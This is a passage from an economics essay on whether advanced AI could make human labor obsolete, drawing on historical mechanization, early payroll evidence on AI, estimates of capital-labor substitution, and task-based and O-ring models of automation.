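### Who would buy the goods

A popular objection is that full automation would defeat itself. If nobody earned wages, nobody could buy what the machines produced, so firms would stop producing it. Martin Ford made this argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, and the technologist Jaron Lanier has made a similar one.

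The standard answer is that when the forty workers in the shirt example lost $4,000 in wages, other people gained $4,000 in lower prices, profits or rent. Automation moves purchasing power from workers to others, and total demand falls only if those others leave the money unused.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas examines when that could happen. Imas begins with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 of each a day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners together want only 200 items a day, so machines that could produce 10,000 stand mostly idle.

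Imas then gives a numerical example for a whole economy. Workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar they receive, and owners, who already have most of what they want, spend 20 cents. People also spend a baseline of 38 regardless of income. With a labor share of 60%, spending out of income averages 62 cents per dollar, so output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100.

AGI now cuts prices by 30% and the labor share to 5%. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, because people soon have enough of them. Spending out of income drops to 23.5 cents per dollar, so output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52. The economy could produce far more than before, but it shrinks by nearly half. To keep output at 100, baseline spending would have to double to 76.5.

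This version assumes that money the owners don't spend is never invested. They might instead use it to build robots or power stations, which would also create demand. When Imas adds investment to the model, investment has to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to prevent a slump. Normally, interest rates would fall until firms wanted to borrow that much. If rates can't fall far enough, output ends up at about 37.

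The argument depends on whether investment could rise so far. Imas considers this unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear, but capable robots could be such projects, as they are in Trammell and Korinek's growth models. The rich also want much more than fish and coconuts. Jeff Bezos, for example, has been spending about $2 billion a year on a rocket company.

Imas concludes that weak demand could slow AI-driven growth but probably would not reverse it. For a reversal, the labor share would have to collapse, owners would have to run out of things to want, and governments would have to do nothing. Imas expects a more gradual change, and notes that earlier generations never imagined wanting air conditioning or video games.

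The economist Seth Benzell and colleagues modeled a slower decline in which, as in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, lower pay for the young reduces saving and capital. Pay falls because software lasts longer, which eventually reduces the demand for new programming. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, with 65% less capital. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

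A shortage of buyers is therefore possible but unlikely to stop automation. Even without a shortage, the economy could keep growing on the spending and investment of those who own machines while everyone else became poorer. Imas's preferred remedy for both problems is a state investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does. The fund would bar people from selling their stakes, since anyone who sold could end up with neither wages nor capital.

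## What two centuries of mechanization show

Over the past two centuries, displaced workers have mostly found other jobs, as in one version of the shirt example. Economists often cite this record against predictions of labor obsolescence.

### Fewer farmers and more jobs

Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 2% in 2000, according to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). Yet in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) points out that the share of Americans with a job rose over the twentieth century and that unemployment shows no long-run increase. Employers hired the children of displaced farm workers and also millions of women who had worked at home without pay. Because the population also grew, from 76 million to 281 million, total employment more than tripled.

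Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) studied American occupations since 1880 and found the greatest disruption between 1940 and 1970, when farm jobs were still disappearing, manual workers were leaving the railroads for factories, and office work was growing rapidly. The years from 1990 to 2017, which include the spread of the internet, were the most stable in nearly 150 years. The American economy has absorbed larger changes in occupations than computers had brought by 2017.

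Autor argues that jobs remain partly because a machine usually takes over some of the tasks in a job and makes the others more valuable. American banks, for example, went from about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. With these machines, each branch needed fewer tellers, and the number per branch fell by about a third between 1988 and 2004. But this made branches cheaper to run, and deregulation let banks open more of them, so the number of urban branches rose by over 40%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. The country had about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010, although they were a smaller share of the workforce.

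Another reason is that people spend their higher incomes on things that machines have barely changed, such as restaurant meals and haircuts. They have also chosen to consume much more instead of working much less. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the income of an average worker in 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but few people wanted to.

People whose work becomes more valuable may still not earn more if others can easily enter their occupation. When American house prices rose, so many people became real estate agents that the average agent earned no more than before.

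### Jobs without a title in 1940

Many Americans work in jobs that the census did not list before the Second World War. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2023) traced these jobs through an index of about 35,000 job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's descriptions of their work. When several people describe a job that doesn't fit any existing title, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared the editions from 1930 to 2018 and excluded titles that merely reworded old ones. The additions include airplane designer in 1950, fingernail technician in 2000 and wind turbine technician in 2010.

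*New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018* estimates that about 60% of people employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The estimate is approximate because the Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each job title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if 60 of an occupation's 100 titles were new, 60% of its workers did new work. When they checked this method against the complete 1940 census, occupations with more new titles had more workers in those titles, but less than proportionally, which suggests that the method may overstate new work. But the Bureau also rarely deletes obsolete titles, which makes new work look smaller.

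Some new titles also describe old activities. Sommeliers entered the index only in 2010, though restaurants had employed them long before. Autor's remark to MIT News that about six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940 is therefore too strong. But even a true figure of 40% would be good evidence that the list of things people do for pay keeps growing.

Autor and colleagues also examined where new work comes from by comparing the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine, for example, matched the work of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, since it could then improve that output or make it more varied. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the work of nail technicians.

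More new job titles appeared where there was more augmentation. Automation did not predict new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected. So the inventions that eliminate jobs do not seem to create the work that replaces them, and the data do not show that other inventions will always create work as fast as it is lost. Job losses from automation appear to have grown since 1980 while gains from augmentation have not, although Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

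The census lists only jobs that people do, so if an invention creates a task that machines do from the start, no new title enters the index. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure such tasks. Their data show that new work has kept appearing and that people have done much of it, but not whether people would still get that work if machines could learn it as quickly as they do.

### Engels' pause

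British workers in the early Industrial Revolution waited a long time for higher pay. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Allen reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, which are adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

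In Allen's explanation, the new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose. The annual return on capital increased from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved part of these profits and invested them in more machines and buildings. Eventually there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to keep up with output.

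Crafts (2020) disputes part of this account in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. Using newer estimates of national income, he finds that output per worker rose by about 16% between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by 12%, so both grew slowly and the gap was small. The population was also growing three times as fast as before 1770, which in earlier times would have pushed wages down by about a quarter.

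The two accounts differ most on the labor share. Allen estimates that it fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, whereas Crafts estimates that it rose from 56% to 60%. The difference comes largely from prices. British cotton goods were getting much cheaper, but workers spent most of their wages on food and other necessities, which were not. Their pay could therefore hold its value relative to what Britain produced while buying little more of what they needed. Crafts measures the labor share with the prices of British output, which is the right measure for this purpose but one for which Allen did not have annual figures. The fall in the labor share is therefore doubtful, but living standards still improved only slowly, at least on the wage series that both use.

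Neither account involves labor obsolescence. In Allen's model, wages recover because capital accumulates and people must work with it. If investors could have put the same profits into robots that did everything a worker did, as in Trammell and Korinek's model, the extra capital would have competed with workers instead.

### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show what happened to people when machines took over their trade. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how the mechanization of cotton first helped British weavers and then ruined them.

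Spinning was mechanized first. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. The cheap yarn still had to be woven into cloth, and many former spinners took up weaving because it was easy to learn and they could do it at home. Weavers prospered from about 1780 to 1800. According to the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, many economists of the day concluded from this example that machinery would be similarly painless in every trade.

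Then manufacturers mechanized weaving too. A handloom weaver earned about 240 pence (£1) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Food and other goods did not become cheap enough to make up for this, and real pay had more than halved by 1820. Parliamentary investigators calculated that a week's earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

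Power looms probably don't explain all of the early decline in handloom weavers' pay. Pay per piece started to fall around 1800, but Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, when there were 240,000 handloom weavers. The trade was also bound to get crowded because anyone could enter it. But by the mid-1820s a power loom could work more than seven times as fast as a handloom, and weavers' pay never recovered.

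Few handloom weavers could leave the trade. Factories that wove cloth employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to take the rest. Some weavers also disliked factory discipline. The number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and was still about that high in the early 1830s. Anyone who judged the trade by employment alone would have thought it was thriving. The high employment rates of the past two centuries therefore can't prove that work kept its value, but the long rise in real wages does.

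### The early evidence on AI

The most detailed American evidence on AI comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use monthly ADP data on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or perform.

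The sample shows no widespread job losses after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2026, employment had risen by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% eleven months earlier. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more.

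AI is a plausible cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is responsible. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The sample also overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations.

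The gap may extend to slightly older workers. In later figures from ADP Research, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds in July 2026 was 2.1% lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and 1.8% higher in the least exposed jobs.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, doubts that AI is behind young people's difficulties in the job market. Its *Class of 2026* shows unemployment rising over three years among young people with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is a good argument against blaming AI for the weak job market as a whole, but it doesn't explain why young people's employment fell in exposed occupations and grew in the others.

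Evidence from Denmark is harder to reconcile with a large effect of AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official monthly records of pay and hours through December 2024. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes change over time in groups that a development affects to different degrees. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers said the tools made them more productive. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The content of jobs did change, with new tasks such as checking AI output.

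*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the Danish research found a decline in employment among young Danes similar to the American one, but unrelated to whether their employers had adopted AI. That counts against AI as the explanation, at least up to the end of 2024. Since then AI systems have become much more capable, and the American gap has grown. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, which found that the mix of American occupations remained broadly stable.

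In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* attributed this stability to the difference between tasks and jobs. Its main example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five or ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but the United States is short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with a patient's history, judge how urgent a case is, explain the results and sign the report. An aging population also needs more scans.

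These studies all measure whether people lose particular jobs, hours or pay while machines can do only part of the work. Their results so far fit the historical pattern, except possibly for young Americans in exposed occupations.

### How many cases the record contains

Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past* states the usual inference in its title, though its author admits that nobody knows how AI will change work. The past's usefulness as a guide depends partly on how many separate cases it contains.

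Quartz counts three waves of automation, in farming, factories and offices. A longer list could reach a dozen by including spinning, railways, cars and industrial robots. These cases are not independent, because each recovery depended on some other part of the economy that machines had not yet reached. The children of farm workers found jobs in factories, and when factories needed fewer people, offices and services were hiring. The two centuries look more like one long experiment, observed mostly in Britain and the United States, than a dozen separate ones.

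A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much confidence such a record can support. If a pattern has held in all of n cases, and nothing else is known, the chance that it breaks in the next case is 1/(n + 2). With three waves, this is one in five. If each of the 200 years counts as a separate case instead, the chance of a break next year is only about 0.5%, but the chance of a break within the next 67 years, the average length of a wave if three of them fill two centuries, is 25%.

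These figures are not forecasts, because Laplace's rule assumes that the next case is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and full automation would not be. Every earlier machine left some tasks to people. Spinning machines left weaving, tractors left driving and all factory and office work, and cash machines left selling loans. In an 1817 letter that Acemoglu and Johnson quote, Ricardo wrote that no new machine "entirely supersedes the use of the labour of man", though he changed his mind about machinery four years later.

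Automatic elevators eliminated nearly all elevator operator jobs, and new ways of communicating did the same to telegraph operator jobs, but people made a living by doing other work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute continued employment and rising wages in earlier waves of mechanization to the generality of human capability, which let people move to work that the machines couldn't do. AGI would by definition have the same generality. If machines could do every job as cheaply as they run an elevator, displaced workers would have no other occupation to move to.

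However finely the historical record is divided, it contains no case in which machines could do all human work. Even a long rise in wages is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in such a case. In Hanson's growth model, wages also rise at first and fall only later, so an economy on its way to labor obsolescence could have a history much like the real one.

Autor largely accepts this limit. He wrote in 2015 that past experience "cannot settle arguments" about future automation, and that no economic law guarantees every adult a living from work. He expected people to remain necessary because many tasks call for flexibility, judgment and common sense, which programmers can't reduce to explicit rules. His reason is a claim about what machines can do, so engineers could prove it wrong.

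### The record of failed predictions

Economists have good reason to doubt predictions of the end of work, because people have made them for a long time and have been wrong every time. Those who made the predictions usually had a reason to think that their own period was different. In 1961, for example, *Time* argued that many new industries no longer hired more people than they put out of work, as new industries once had. A commission on automation that President Lyndon Johnson appointed in 1964 concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and the following decades proved it right. A forecaster who hears the same argument about AI should use base-rate reasoning, which starts from how often similar predictions have come true and only then considers the details of the new case.

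The usual list of failed predictions about machines and jobs includes some weak examples. *Chicago Booth Review* begins its list with Queen Elizabeth I, who is supposed to have refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because it would make beggars of her subjects. Merchants and Mechanics' *Why Nations Fail* (2017) traces the story to old stocking knitters whose memories a historian recorded in 1831, and no document supports it. The list also includes John Maynard Keynes, who popularized the term "technological unemployment" in 1930 but expected the problem to be temporary.

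The predictions that did fail were wrong in two different ways. *Time* was wrong about the effects of machines that already existed or soon would. That mistake, like Hinton's advice about radiologists, is a reason to doubt anyone who predicts mass unemployment because AI is taking over some tasks. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do. In 1965 he predicted that they could do any human work within twenty years, but he did not expect this to ruin workers. A year later, in a passage that Autor quotes, he called automation a "bogeyman" and said that the world's economic problems would remain problems of scarcity. His failed prediction is a reason to doubt that such machines will arrive on schedule, but it is not evidence about wages once they do.

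Forecasters who count the failed predictions of full automation should also count the poor record of predictions about what machines will never do, or won't do for a long time. Autor noted in 2015 that computers had begun to drive vehicles and analyze legal documents, tasks that experts had considered off limits only a few years earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a software engineering test on which the best AI score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

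The probability of labor obsolescence is the probability that machines become able to do all work, multiplied by the probability that human work then loses its value. Suppose somebody puts the first at 50% within thirty years, then lowers it to 10% after considering the forecasts of Simon and the other enthusiasts. The overall probability falls to a fifth of what it was. That would be a sensible use of history, and it gives economists a reason to spend most of their time on partial automation. But the second probability doesn't change, because no past forecast has tested it. To estimate it, economists need a theory of what people's work is worth when machines can do the same things.

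## Complementarity between machines and workers

The standard economic theory of wages treats machines mainly as complements to workers, so adding machines raises pay. Whether adding machines would still raise pay under full automation depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, and on the production function economists choose.

### The standard production function

The function most often used to study substitution is

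Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. The weights of capital and labor in production are a and 1−a, where a is between 0 and 1. Economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function because σ is the same however much capital and labor the economy uses. Robert Solow introduced it in 1956. When σ is exactly 1, the exponents involve a division by zero, but as σ approaches 1, the function approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a·L^(1−a), which has the same form as Zeira's simplest model.

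σ describes how a firm responds to prices. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital. If σ is 0.5, the firm will use about 5% more capital per worker, so its wage bill will grow relative to its spending on machines. If σ is 2, it will use about 20% more capital per worker, so its wage bill will shrink relative to its spending on machines.

Now suppose that a is 0.4, that there is one unit of labor, and that capital rises from 1 unit to 10. At the start, output is 1, the labor share is 60% and the wage is 0.60, whatever the value of σ. With ten units of capital, the results are:

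| σ | Output | Labor share | Wage | Output if nobody worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 94% | 1.46 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 60% | 1.51 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.48 | 32% | 1.12 | 1.60 |

The wage rises in every row, whether the labor share rises, stays the same or falls. Even if σ were infinite, the wage would stay at 0.60.

Trammell and Korinek prove that this holds for any production function with two inputs, constant returns to scale and returns to capital that do not increase as capital accumulates. To see why, suppose the bakery from the beginning has ten ovens, each earning its owners 40 loaves a day. An eleventh oven adds about 39 loaves to output, but because there are now fewer bakers per oven, each oven earns only 38. The owners now receive 418 loaves, 18 more than before, and the other 21 loaves of new output go to the bakers. In general, extra capital lowers the return on existing capital,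 and the income its owners lose goes to workers, since there is nobody else to receive it.

An economist who chooses such a function has assumed that wages will not fall as machines accumulate. If wages start high enough to live on, labor obsolescence in the strong sense cannot occur. If σ is also 1 or less, obsolescence in the weaker sense is impossible too, because an economy without workers produces nothing.

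More capital can lower some people's pay if the model adds land as a third input or workers of different skills. A change in *a* affects wages more directly. If *a* rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at the starting point, output would still be 1, but the wage would drop from 0.60 to 0.10. Economists who use the function usually hold *a* constant, so they study the effect of having more machines and leave out the effect of machines taking over more kinds of work.

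### Estimates of σ

To estimate σ, economists need to know how firms respond over decades to a change in the relative cost of machines and workers. Most of their data cover year-to-year changes, and within a year a factory is largely stuck with the machines it already has. Chirinko (2008), in a survey of the field, calls this mismatch the fundamental difficulty. Interest rates also tend to rise when firms want to invest more. Investment and the cost of capital then rise together, which makes firms look less sensitive to cost than they are.

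Many of the studies in the survey examine how much capital firms use per unit of output when its user cost changes, meaning the yearly cost of using a machine, including interest, wear and taxes. To reduce the effect of short-run fluctuations, Chirinko and co-authors split the years in their data into two halves, averaged each firm's figures within each half, and compared the averages. That gave a σ of 0.40 for a large group of American firms, while two other methods gave 0.52 and 0.54 for the same firms. Estimates in the survey range from zero to 3.4, but Chirinko concludes that most of the evidence points to a value between 0.4 and 0.6.

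A later and much larger review reached a similar or lower figure. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make the Cobb-Douglas function look reasonable. But less precise estimates tended to be larger. If researchers published everything they found, imprecise estimates would be too high as often as too low. The pattern suggests that researchers kept trying until they had a clearly positive result, which has to be large when the data are noisy. Correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5.

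Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries, and to studies that use data on firms' demand for capital as well as labor. This lowered the average to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. Readers who disagree with these choices of method can use the earlier average of 0.5, which is still well below 1.

The best-known estimate of σ above 1 comes from *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013). The paper found that the share of corporate income paid to workers worldwide fell from about 65% in 1975 to about 60% over the following 35 years. In the same period, the price of investment goods, such as computers and machinery, fell by 25% relative to consumer goods. Labor's share fell most in the countries where this relative price fell most, which implies a σ of about 1.25. At that value, cheaper investment goods explain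 about half of the worldwide decline in labor's share.

Karabarbounis and Neiman acknowledge that most other estimates of σ are below 1. Their own estimate relies on comparisons between countries, and Gechert and colleagues find that such comparisons tend to produce high values. Glover and Short (2019) used Karabarbounis and Neiman's data and estimated a σ near or below 1, which is too low for capital accumulation to explain the falling labor share.

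The evidence therefore favors a σ below 1 for the machines of the past several decades, which supports the view that they complemented workers. A σ below 1 also limits how much adding machines alone could raise output. In the example above, with a σ of 0.3, ten times as much capital would raise output by only 24%. With a σ of 1.25, output would nearly triple and the labor share would fall from 60% to 49%, but the wage would still more than double.

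### Steady growth and Uzawa's theorem

When σ is low, adding machines raises output too little to have sustained two centuries of growth. In most growth models, that growth comes from labor-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as adding workers. For example, a better way of organizing an office might let one clerk do the work of two.

Economists have a mathematical reason for relying on labor-augmenting technology. Jones and Scrimgeour (2004) write in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem* that "we often want our models to exhibit steady-state growth." In a steady state, output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates forever. Such models are easier to solve, and they reproduce the regularities that Kaldor identified, including the stable labor share. In 1961, Hirofumi Uzawa proved that steady growth in output per worker, with constant labor and capital shares above zero,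 is possible only if technical progress is labor-augmenting.

Suppose the population is constant and output grows by 2% a year, doubling in 35 years. Capital doubles too, because people build it by saving a constant fraction of output. Under constant returns to scale, doubling capital alone would not double output. The effective amount of labor must also double, so each worker must do the work of two. If technology also made each machine twice as effective, effective capital would quadruple while effective labor only doubled, and the labor share would change. The labor share would stay constant if σ were exactly 1, but in that case economists can rewrite any improvement in machines as an improvement in labor.

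Uzawa's theorem assumes, rather than shows, that labor will keep its share of income. Jones and Scrimgeour explain that they require shares above zero mainly to exclude models of the form Y = A·K, in which capital alone drives growth. Zeira's model takes this form when machines do every task. A model that satisfies the theorem's conditions therefore cannot represent full automation.

Trammell and Korinek use an argument from a 2003 paper by Acemoglu to explain why inventors would concentrate on labor-augmenting technology. When σ is 1 or less, labor is the scarce input that limits output, so inventions that make labor more productive are usually the most profitable. But if machines become good substitutes for people, a shortage of workers no longer limits the use of capital, which is the plentiful input, and inventors gain more by improving machines. The incentive that keeps growth steady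 in these models would disappear just when labor was becoming obsolete.

The regularities are also less secure than when economists built their models around them. Karabarbounis and Neiman found a downward trend in the labor share in 38 of 56 countries. Trammell and Korinek point out that constant growth is also unusual over a longer period, since growth accelerated sharply with the Industrial Revolution. Steady-state models are still sensible for studying an economy like that of the twentieth century, but they are not evidence that the future will resemble it.

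### The race between automation and new tasks

If σ is below 1, more plentiful machines should have raised the labor share, but it has fallen. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model can explain the fall because it lets machines take over work that people used to do, which can change the parameter a in the CES function.

*The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), the working paper that led to their 2018 article, arranges tasks from oldest to newest. Machines can do the older tasks, and people do the rest. Automation lets machines take over the oldest tasks still done by people, while inventors create new tasks that replace the oldest ones of all.

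Consider an economy with 100 tasks, each of which receives 1% of all spending. People do 60 of them and machines do 40, so the labor share is 60%. If machines take over ten more tasks, the labor share falls to 50%, which is called the displacement effect. Automation also lowers costs and raises output, which increases the demand for people in the 50 tasks they still do. The wage rises only if output grows by more than 20%, because labor now receives 50% of output instead of 60%. A machine that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces won't raise output by that much.

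Next, inventors create ten new tasks for people, and ten old tasks done by machines fall out of use. People again do 60 of the 100 tasks, and the labor share returns to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they show that new tasks in which people have the advantage always raise both the labor share and the demand for labor.

The model also has a force that can balance the two effects. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, workers become cheaper to employ, so inventors gain less from replacing them and more from creating tasks for them. Unless capital is very cheap relative to labor, this lets the economy grow steadily with a constant labor share.

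In the United States, the balance seems to have moved against workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to separate the effects and attributed slower employment growth over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. Their result agrees with what Autor and colleagues found about new job titles, and it explains how the labor share could fall even though σ was below 1.

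This argument depends on people having the advantage in new tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo assume. The usual justification is that a new task is poorly understood at first. Nobody has written down its steps or designed a machine for it, but a person can start with rough instructions, ask questions and learn from mistakes. Engineers can build a machine for the task once it becomes routine.

The delay between a task's invention and its automation is therefore very important. Suppose two of the 100 tasks are new each year and people do each one for 30 years before machines take it over. People then do 2 × 30 = 60 tasks at any time. With new tasks appearing at the same rate, people do only ten if machines take over each task after five years. If machines take six months, people do one, and the labor share in this simple economy is 1%.

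An AI system that could follow rough instructions and learn on the job would have the abilities that give people their head start. Trammell and Korinek argue that human abilities are finite, so machines that could reproduce all of them could do any task that people can do, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. They add that forecasts based on how quickly AI is automating existing tasks will underestimate how far away full automation is, because new tasks keep appearing and are often more complex.

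In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn tasks from data. Data make machines more productive at the tasks they already do and let them take over others. Depending on the conditions, automation either stops partway or eventually reaches every task. Even in the second case, the last stretch is slow, and the share of tasks left to people declines according to a power law. If that share halved every time the elapsed time doubled, for example, 10% after ten years would become 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty. Despite this slow finish, when capital also accumulates, wages in the model stagnate in the long run while growth becomes explosive.

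### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

The task model covers the whole economy, and the example above gives each task its own budget, but tasks in real jobs often depend on one another. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat, neither of whom is much use. Imas traces the idea to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

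*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In its model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

Suppose, for example, that a job has four tasks, a worker has eight hours a day, and the quality of each task equals the number of hours the worker spends on it. If the worker spends two hours on each task, the day's output is worth 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The table shows the value of that output when machines that cost nothing to run take over some of the tasks.

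| Tasks left to the worker | Machine quality 1 | Machine quality 3 | Machine quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 19 | 57 | 190 |
| 2 | 16 | 144 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 8 | 216 | 8,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 81 | 10,000 |

Comparing a worker with a machine one task at a time can lead an employer to automate too little or too much. A worker who divides eight hours equally among four tasks achieves a quality of 2 on each. A machine of quality 1 is still worth using for one task because it frees two hours for the other three. A machine of quality 3 would do better than this worker on every task, but the employer does best to leave one task to the worker, who can then spend all eight hours on it and reach a quality of 8.

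Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation. They also find that common indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task in an occupation, overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another, which is a reason for caution in reading them as forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a blog post about the paper, goes further and cites the paper as another sign that the labor share is unlikely to collapse.

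The example doesn't support that conclusion for full automation. The most an employer would pay the worker is the difference between the best output with the worker and the output of machines alone. Before there are machines, this is 16, because nothing is produced without the worker. With machines of quality 3, it is 216 − 81 = 135. It peaks at 432 when machine quality reaches 6, and falls to zero at a quality of 8, when machines match what the worker can do by spending the whole day on one task. So dependence between tasks can raise a worker's value for a long time, but that value can then fall from its peak to zero while machines improve by only a third. Even before that, workers may not receive the gain if many others can do the remaining task.

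Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation may be profitable only if a firm automates several tasks together, so adoption can come in jumps even when machines improve smoothly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a related result by treating production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step alone or with help from AI, or AI can do several neighboring steps in an unbroken chain. A firm may then give AI a step that a person would do better. If AI writes, translates and formats a report, for instance, the improvement from a slightly better human translator may not justify the time spent handing over the work.

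Consistent with this account, Demirer and colleagues find that AI tends to carry out steps that are next to one another, and is more likely to do a step if it also does a neighboring one. Jobs see less automation when the steps suited to AI are scattered among others. This protects people whose work mixes many kinds of steps, but the protection weakens as AI becomes able to do the steps in between. The dependence between tasks that keeps people in a job during partial automation can then speed up their replacement.

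### Whether past estimates apply to AI

Economists who expect AI to complement workers can cite decades of estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Most of these estimates are below 1, and they cover many industries and several generations of machinery. A forecaster without special knowledge of AI could treat this record as a base rate and expect σ to stay where it has been. Trammell and Korinek accept that capital and labor are complements today, but their central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own.

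The case against relying on the old estimates is that σ depends on what machines can do. Looms, trucks and spreadsheets all needed people to run them, so σ was low because a firm that bought more of them without hiring anyone soon gained little. Arrow, Solow and two co-authors, who popularized the CES function, suggested in a passage of their 1961 paper quoted by Chirinko that economic development itself might change σ for the economy as a whole.

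Estimates for computers offer some evidence that the type of machine matters. One study in Chirinko's survey found an elasticity of 0.18 for American investment as a whole and 1.59 for investment in computers, and a British study found 0.32 and 1.33 respectively. These figures show that firms buy many more computers when computers become cheaper. But the computers may replace older equipment as well as people, so the figures are weak evidence that computers were already good substitutes for workers.

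A σ above 1 would not be enough to make labor obsolete either. With Karabarbounis and Neiman's figure of 1.25 and the same a of 0.4, ten units of capital would produce 2.86 units of output with one unit of labor, but only 0.10 with none. Even at this high estimate, production depends almost completely on people, so an argument for obsolescence has to assume a kind of machine that does not appear in the data.

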